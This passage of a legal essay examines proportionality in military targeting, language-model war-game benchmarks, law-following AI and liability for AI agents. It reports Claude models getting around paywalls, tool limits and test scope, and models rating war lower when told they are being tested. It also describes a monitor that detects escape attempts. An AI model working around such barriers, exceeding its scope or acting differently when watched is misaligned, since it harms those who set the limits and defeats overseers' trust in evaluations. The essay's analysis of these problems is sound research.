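A single expected figure can also hide the risk of a much worse outcome. Suppose one attack is certain to kill four civilians and another has a one-in-ten chance of killing 40. The expected number of deaths is four in both cases, but a commander might reasonably treat them differently. The Protocol doesn't specify whether to multiply harm by its probability. Gisel reports a suggestion that the balance should include both the likelihood and the size of the harm and the advantage. The commander would still have to decide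 how much weight to give a small chance of a disaster.

The military advantage is harder to estimate than the harm, though the law limits what may count as an advantage. The JURIST commentary *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) rejects weighing civilian deaths against "the survival of the state", because the advantage must come from the particular attack. A program could flag an argument that relies on such a broad aim. But the experts were divided over how much a legitimate advantage is worth in civilian lives, and a program could not work that out from the law.

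### Casualty thresholds

Some militaries have set their own non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths at which an attack needs more senior approval. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, reports two American examples that the legal scholar Gregory McNeal pieced together from leaked documents and testimony. The value was 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and reportedly 35 in Afghanistan in 2008. Decisions on attacks above these figures could go to the Secretary of Defense or the president.

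A threshold used this way is a form of deference, since it determines who decides, not whether the attack is lawful. It becomes a crude form of commensuration if officers treat it as the number of civilians they are allowed to kill. The number doesn't reflect the military advantage, so an attack expected to kill 29 civilians for almost no gain would fall below a threshold of 30, although it would plainly be excessive. An attack expected to kill 31 might be lawful if the gain were large enough. Software that approved every attack below the threshold would therefore apply a different rule from the Protocol's.

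Thresholds also reflect policy. NATO said that it applied a standard of "zero expectation" of civilian deaths or injuries in its Libyan campaign, and that this went beyond what the law required. Gillard notes that when a military follows a stricter policy, its conduct does not show how it interprets the law. An AI trained on past approvals would have the same difficulty inferring the law from them. It would learn whatever limits were politically acceptable in those campaigns and might apply them in a different war.

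Limiting the expected deaths in each attack doesn't limit total civilian deaths. If software helps a military approve 100 attacks instead of ten, each with 20 expected deaths, the expected total rises from 200 to 2,000, although no single attack is expected to kill more people. In the *Kupreškić* case, the Yugoslavia tribunal suggested that repeated attacks in the grey area between lawful and unlawful might together break the law. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing replied that a series of lawful attacks doesn't become a crime just because there are many of them. If the committee is right, the proportionality rule alone gives civilians little protection against an increase in the number of attacks.

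### Does counting displace judgment?

*The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (2026) argues that relying too heavily on computational models can displace the judgment that the proportionality rule requires, and may make civilian harm seem normal. It traces the use of numbers in targeting from the Vietnam War to today's decision-support systems, which use AI to analyse information and recommend actions to commanders. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from the Dutch research centre HCSS, warns that the speed and scale of these systems could make the problem worse and strengthen an illusion of precision.

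If an officer sees an estimate of eight civilian deaths next to a threshold of ten, the comparison makes the attack look acceptable, but it doesn't show whether those deaths are avoidable. The law also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. According to the 2026 article, this duty comes before the proportionality assessment and continues during it. Software that checks only whether the harm is excessive makes the same mistake as a court that skips the necessity stage and goes straight to balancing. Automation bias makes the officer less likely to notice the mistake.

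This danger is plausible, but the argument doesn't establish how often it happens, and the judgment that software might displace is not very reliable. If two officers have private limits of five and 45, leaving those limits unwritten doesn't make them less arbitrary.

Defenders of explicit estimates can point out that a written number is easier to challenge. Gillard recommends that militaries develop ways to inform commanders about expected harm and help them give it weight. Experts at the 2016 meeting suggested ways to make decisions less subjective, including technology for estimating harm, legal training, access to military lawyers and referral to senior officers.

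Estimates of civilian deaths can reduce harm if militaries compare them with results. Suppose a military approves 50 attacks with an average estimate of two civilian deaths each, and 300 civilians die instead of 100. The ban on hindsight protects the commander who relied on the first estimate, but it gives much less protection to one who uses the same method for the fifty-first attack, because information about the earlier errors is available by then.

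Records can also expose bad decisions. Gisel mentions a proposal that militaries record their decisions and release the records after some time, so that outsiders could review them and see what standards commanders apply. The main obstacle is secrecy, since a military may not want to reveal its intelligence or what it hoped to gain.

The two sides need not conflict if the software reports only the harm it expects and how uncertain that estimate is, while a named person records the military advantage and why it justifies the harm. A system that returned only "proportionate" would lose most of the benefit, because a reviewer couldn't tell whether the estimate or the weighing was wrong. The judges in *Gotovina* faced a similar problem when the trial judgment didn't set out the comparison between harm and advantage.

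### What tests of language models measure

Drinkall tested how the language models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 behave in a simulated war. Each model played 30 simulations, in which it controlled all six fictional nations and chose their actions from a list of diplomatic and military options over 14 turns.

| Model | Simulations with an attack on a purely civilian target | Average number of such attacks |
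|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 |

These attacks break the rule against targeting civilians, so they were wrong whatever military advantage they offered. Drinkall also assigned each civilian or dual-use target a casualty figure based on past conflicts. The average figure for the targets the models chose rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. This suggests that the models accepted more harm as the war went on, but it doesn't show that the harm was excessive, because the figures leave out military advantage.

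Half the actions on the list were attacks, which may have encouraged aggression, and Drinkall had no human players for comparison. Newer models have also replaced all three that were tested, so the results are a poor guide to what current systems would do.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, most of them newer than Drinkall's, on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The share of plans that complied with the law ranged from 31% for a small model that can run on a laptop to 92% for Claude Opus 4.6. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total. The leading models mostly made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when several military aims competed.

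The scores depend on how Li and colleagues defined a correct answer. Three military law experts turned proportionality into a checklist based on earlier cases, and three of the nine language models being tested used it to grade the answers. This makes the grading more consistent, but the experts did much of the weighing when they wrote the checklist. Given how little the experts in *Unreliable Protection* agreed, three other experts might have written a different one. A score of 92% therefore measures agreement with this checklist, which is least likely to mean that the model was right in the hardest cases.

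*ARMOR 2025* (2026), another test, includes a question about an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can answer correctly by reciting the rule, without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

Researchers can study weighing more directly by changing one fact at a time and seeing how the answer changes. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) did this with 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. In 32 scenarios, the models rated how willing they would be to start a war on a scale from 0 to 100. In half the runs, Chupilkin added one sentence telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values, and the average rating fell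 from about 21 to 7.

The sentence also changed which factors influenced the models' answers. The table shows the effect of raising each factor from low to high, in standard deviations, a measure of how much a model's answers vary.

| Factor | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian casualties | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Support at home | 0.60 | 0.30 |

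The models mainly gave less weight to success and to support at home. The small rise in the weight they gave to civilian casualties could be due to chance. The experiment was about starting a war, which is a different legal question from whether one attack is proportionate. It also described casualties only as "low" or "high", so it can't be used to work out an exchange rate. But it gives a military good reason to doubt that a model will weigh civilian lives in use as it did in an official test. None of these four studies compares a model's judgment of what is excessive with the judgments of commanders given the same facts, and a designer who wanted to copy commanders would need that comparison.

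### What states and the Red Cross say

The ICRC describes decision-support systems as tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decisions. A post on the ICRC's blog calls it imperative to preserve human judgment in systems that can select and attack targets, although a blog post isn't necessarily the organisation's official position. The Protocol places the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Drinkall cites the legal scholar Marco Sassòli's point that the law of war addresses only human beings, so a machine can neither obey nor break it.

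States agree less about when a person has to exercise this judgment, and have not settled whether existing law requires a human decision each time a weapon selects a target. In 2023, seven states, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, proposed draft articles on autonomous weapons to a UN group of government experts. Under the draft, people applying the proportionality rule would have to consider whether civilians will be present where and when the weapon operates, and how well the weapon performs.

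This would let people do the weighing before they launch the weapon, but the facts can change afterward. The Protocol requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. The experts at the 2016 meeting gave the example of a pilot who arrives to find more civilians than expected and has to assess the attack again. If a weapon can't detect such a change, the people who launch it have to limit where and for how long it operates, so that their original assessment is still likely to hold when it attacks.

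## What does reasonable care require of an AI agent?

Commanders can limit where and for how long a weapon operates, but people who hand office work to an AI agent often set no such limits. Suppose a shop manager asks an agent to update the prices on the shop's website before opening time. The agent's account can edit product descriptions but not prices. In a shared folder, it finds a note with the accountant's password, which would let it finish in a minute. The manager never mentioned the password, and the shop has no policy about it. Computer misuse laws prohibit access without permission, but it is unclear whether the manager's request gave the agent permission to use the accountant's account. If the agent stops, the shop will sell at the old prices all morning, but if it logs in as the accountant, it will also have access to the payroll.

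### Building agents to obey the law

Some researchers want designers to make AI agents obey the laws that would bind a person doing the same work, an idea called law-following AI. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) treats this idea as part of a wider field. An agent can take its limits from the content of the law, so that it doesn't lie in an advertisement or copy photographs without a licence, even if no law applies to the agent itself. It can also use lawyers' methods for interpreting unclear texts. Designers can also model the agent's relationship with its user on a legal relationship between people, such as that between employee and employer. Cullen O'Keefe, a co-author of the paper, and others have proposed going further and changing the law to impose duties directly on AI systems.

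The main argument for this approach is legitimacy. Legislatures and courts make law in public, and citizens can contest it, whereas the companies that train AI systems write most of the principles those systems follow. Kolt and colleagues call obeying the law a lower bound, because a great deal of harmful behaviour is legal. They also warn against perfect obedience, since most people accept that a driver may speed in a medical emergency.

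They concede that law is often ambiguous and disputed, but reply that every instruction in ordinary language has this problem, and that legal systems at least have partial remedies, such as precedents and rules of interpretation. Suppose a company gives a model a standing instruction to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to work out who runs some anonymous social media accounts. A legally aligned model would look at similar past cases and at the purpose of the instruction before deciding.

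This reply is fair, but the remedies were designed for courts, which hear both sides and whose mistakes a higher court can correct. An agent in the middle of a task hears only from its user. Kolt and colleagues also praise balancing tests and proportionality as ways to resolve conflicts between values, and they think current AI training largely lacks such methods. But an agent with a duty to act proportionately must still weigh the conflicting values itself.

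The law of agency is more helpful. It governs people who act for others, and it requires them to stay within their authority, avoid conflicts of interest and sometimes ask for clarification. In American law, an agent has authority to do what it reasonably believes its principal wants. The manager wants the new prices online, but may not want the agent to log in to the accountant's account. If the account belongs to an outside accounting firm, the manager may have no power to permit the login. "Reasonably believes" is another open standard, but it focuses the agent on whose decision the login is rather than on how much harm it would do.

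### Narrowing a model's discretion

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-4 behaved as the operator of a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. A passenger told GPT-4 that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple then asked for the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. Later, told that some time had passed, it applied the same law differently and let them out, because keeping them there now risked more harm than good.

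Legal systems limit this kind of discretion in two ways that He and colleagues imitate. Judges follow conventions for reading statutes, called canons of construction, and government agencies replace vague statutes with more precise regulations.

Researchers took 56 principles from the first constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and reworded them as rules for a model's responses. Five openly available models then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about universal equality and one about wanting only humanity's benefit, the models disagreed in more than 85% of the conversations.

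To imitate the canons, the researchers wrote twelve strategies for the models to use when reading a rule, including a narrow reading that stays close to the text and a broad one that follows the rule's purpose. They tested these on the five rules that divided the models most, using 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was highest, or close to it, when the models had no strategy to follow. Many strategies reduced disagreement over a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

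To imitate the agencies, the researchers had a small model rewrite five rules. A larger model judged each new version once under each of the twelve strategies, and the researchers kept versions that reduced disagreement. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 if all twelve verdicts agree, about 0.41 if one differs, and 1 if they split six to six.

| What the rule is about | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
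|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, reputation and property | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large reductions, but some of them probably come from making the rules less demanding. The original rule on torture required a response to "discourage and oppose" it, while the new one only forbids promoting or condoning it. A cake recipe arguably breaks the original rule because it doesn't oppose torture, but it clearly satisfies the new one. Similarly, a duty to respect everyone's privacy became a duty not to infringe it. Most of the seven people who compared the old and new wording saw no substantial change in meaning in the versions the researchers selected. Even so, it is easier to agree that a rule doesn't require anything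 of a cake recipe than to agree on how it applies when two interests conflict.

Agreement also doesn't make an answer correct. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee the result the rule's author intended, and that decision-makers sometimes have good reasons to want ambiguity. If all twelve verdicts held that a quick login to change some prices infringes nobody's privacy, they would show that one model reads the rule consistently, but the accountant might still object. A designer who tells every agent to read such rules narrowly has largely decided what the agents will do with the password.

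### Open standards in developers' own documents

The constitution that supplied these rules relies heavily on open standards. One of its principles prefers the response that a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely give. This standard resembles the reasonable person in negligence law, but also includes good manners. In Anthropic's original training method, a model revised its answers to satisfy one randomly chosen principle at a time, with no fixed way to resolve conflicts between principles. Kolt and colleagues describe the new constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, as an attempt to fix this. It generally favours good judgment over strict rules, and suggests that Claude consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position.

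OpenAI's Model Spec instead ranks instructions by their source, which it calls a chain of command. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. The document also requires models to comply with applicable law. The ranking resolves conflicts between a user and OpenAI, but it can't resolve conflicts between instructions of the same rank or clarify vague ones. Kolt and colleagues note that the Model Spec's guidance on the principle "uphold fairness" consists of a few short scenarios.

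Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). It puts human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026).

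| Document | Main way to settle a conflict | Likely result for the password |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | The judgment of a conscientious professional | Ask the manager |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | The rank of each instruction, within the law | Depends on whether the law or a higher instruction forbids the login |
| Microsoft's draft code | Human control before finishing the task | Leave the prices alone, if the login counts as a workaround |

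Microsoft's approach is the closest to a rule, because the agent can't justify a workaround by how important the task is. But somebody still has to decide what counts as a workaround. Using the password is part of the job if the accountant left the note for whoever updates the website, but it evades a restriction if the accountant left the note there by accident. The agent can't tell which from the note alone, so applying even this rule requires a judgment about what other people wanted.

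### What would a careful agent have done?

AI agents already face these choices. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its browsing tool. US government agencies ran some of the websites. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

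A case that became public later that month arose during ordinary work. Anthropic was using Claude to collect public data for an internal statistics project, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026), which relays reports by Axios and the Guardian. The state of Georgia charges for vote totals. An old version of the state agency's website issued access tokens to visitors, so Claude requested one without being asked to and got the totals without paying. It didn't reach any individual voter's record.

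A careful agent that noticed Georgia's fee for the totals would have reported the price and let somebody at Anthropic decide whether to pay. The state had set the terms on which people could have the totals, and neither Claude nor its user had the authority to waive them. Claude's conduct could be defended on the grounds that the totals were public information, the website itself issued the token, nobody was hurt, and plenty of people would have done the same. But common practice doesn't define due care, and the lack of harm is misleading because copying a file costs the state almost nothing. An agent that weighed harm against benefit each time would nearly always take the data, and Georgia would rarely collect its fee. If Claude had no way of knowing about the fee, requesting the token looks more like an innocent mistake.

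It helps to distinguish faults from barriers. A mistyped link is a fault, because nobody wants it to be broken, and an agent may look for the right address without asking. A fee, a login page or a limit on a tool is usually a barrier, because somebody put it there to control what others do. In the link-shortening cases, the barriers were limits on Claude itself. In the shop, the agent can't be sure which it faces. Somebody may have decided that people who edit descriptions shouldn't set prices, or may have forgotten to tick a box. A short message to the manager would settle it with far less trouble than a payroll mistake would cause.

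Stopping can seem cautious and still harm people. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer orders to a new system and loses access halfway through. If it just stops, half the orders may disappear. A careful agent would check its access before starting, keep the old records until the new ones work, and return the system to a safe state before reporting the problem. Requiring an agent to fail rather than work around a restriction is much safer if the agent has prepared to fail.

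In some tasks, an agent has no reason to stop when it meets a barrier. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left the internet connection on, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic uses in its general releases were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Since the model had been asked to break in, the limit it needed to respect was the edge of the simulation. A careful human tester would get a list of permitted targets and check before touching anything else. Because the testers had asked for an attack, the rate of about one in five is a poor guide to how often an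 agent would misbehave while updating a website.

People can also take precautions that don't require the agent to judge well. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The program then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The availability of such precautions matters when a court decides who was careless.

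### User, deployer or developer?

Suppose the agent uses the accountant's password and, while changing the prices, publishes the payroll. The law doesn't treat the agent as a person, so the employees can't sue it and have to show that some person or company is responsible.

The manager, as the user, might have been careless in telling the agent to get the prices up "whatever it takes". The shop, as the deployer, chose to use the agent and decided which folders it could open. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered an airline to compensate a customer after its website chatbot gave the customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. A shop that lets an agent open a folder of passwords could face a similar finding.

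The developer might be careless if its tests had shown that the agent uses passwords it finds, and it released the agent without a fix or a warning. After the incidents of 2026, a developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen this. A court might also fault other developers for not having a monitoring program like Anthropic's, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, where the tugs had no working radios. (Anthropic built the program for its own tests, so a court would first need evidence that something similar works on customers' tasks.)

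More than one of these parties can be at fault, and a court can divide the loss between them. Training an agent to follow the law also does not absolve its developers or users of responsibility, as Kolt and colleagues state.

### What each test rewards

These claims are about what people did. A court could instead examine what the agent did, but it can't ask about the agent's intent as it would about an employee's. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin therefore argue that the law should hold AI to objective standards. Several such standards are possible.

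Under a reasonable-person test, somebody has to pay for the harm an agent causes if a careful person in its place would have acted differently. In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), the legal scholar Ryan Abbott supports this kind of test for machines that are safer than people. If companies pay for every accident a machine causes, but only for the careless accidents of their human workers, they may keep using people for work that machines do more safely. A reasonable-AI test compares the agent with other AI systems instead. Diamantis's proposal combines the two by comparing an AI's whole record with the average for the task among both people and AI systems. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm its agent causes, however careful everybody was.

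The tests give designers different incentives. Suppose one developer's agents cause 100 harms a year, each costing the victims $10,000. Forty result from acts that a careful employee would have avoided, such as using a password found in a folder. The other 60 result from traps that would have caught a careful employee too. Rival agents cause 120 harms doing the same amount of work. The developer could spend $300,000 a year on a permission check that prevents the 40, and $500,000 on extra testing that prevents the 60. Both are worth their cost, since the check would prevent $400,000 of harm and the testing $600,000.

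| Test | Harms the developer pays for | Permission check | Extra testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable person | 40 | Worth buying | Not worth buying |
| Reasonable AI, judged by its record | None | Not worth buying | Not worth buying |
| Strict liability | 100 | Worth buying | Worth buying |

The reasonable-person test gives a developer an incentive to remove mistakes that people would recognise as careless. It gives no incentive to use an agent's special abilities, such as checking a thousand permissions in a second, to prevent harm that no employee could have prevented. Under the reasonable-AI test, a developer benefits from being a little better than the competition. This can drive steady improvement, because the developer in the example will have to pay once its rivals cause fewer than 100 harms. But if every company's agents get around paywalls, none of them looks unreasonable by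 comparison.

Strict liability gives the developer a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including ones that no court would have thought of. A negligence claim against the developer, judged by the Hand formula, could in principle have the same effect, but the victims would have to identify the missing precaution and prove what it would have cost, which strict liability doesn't require. Strict liability also encourages companies to use agents less where the harm exceeds the company's own profit, which is desirable unless most of the benefit goes to other people.

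Strict liability works only if victims make claims. If only a quarter of them do, the developer in the example pays for 25 harms instead of 100. The permission check then saves it $100,000 and the testing $150,000, less than each costs, so it buys neither. Agents can easily cause harm that nobody notices, and some of the agencies in Anthropic's report may have learned what happened only because Anthropic notified them. A developer that has to pay for each incident it discloses also has a reason not to look for incidents. Strict liability therefore needs something like the incident reports that Kolt and colleagues recommend, and the penalty for hiding an incident must be larger than the cost of reporting it.

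Who is strictly liable also affects each party's incentive to be careful. If the developer always pays, the shop has less reason to keep passwords out of shared folders. If the shop always pays, the developer has less reason to train agents to leave passwords alone, although shops may stop buying agents that cost them money. A court could hold the developer liable by default, because the developer can fix a fault for every customer at once, and reduce that liability where the shop or the manager was careless.

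Deciding whether the shop was careless means applying an open standard again. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive also relies on an open standard. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for some kinds of harm from defects, without proof that they were careless. But a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a court would still have to decide whether people are entitled to expect an agent to leave a stray password alone.
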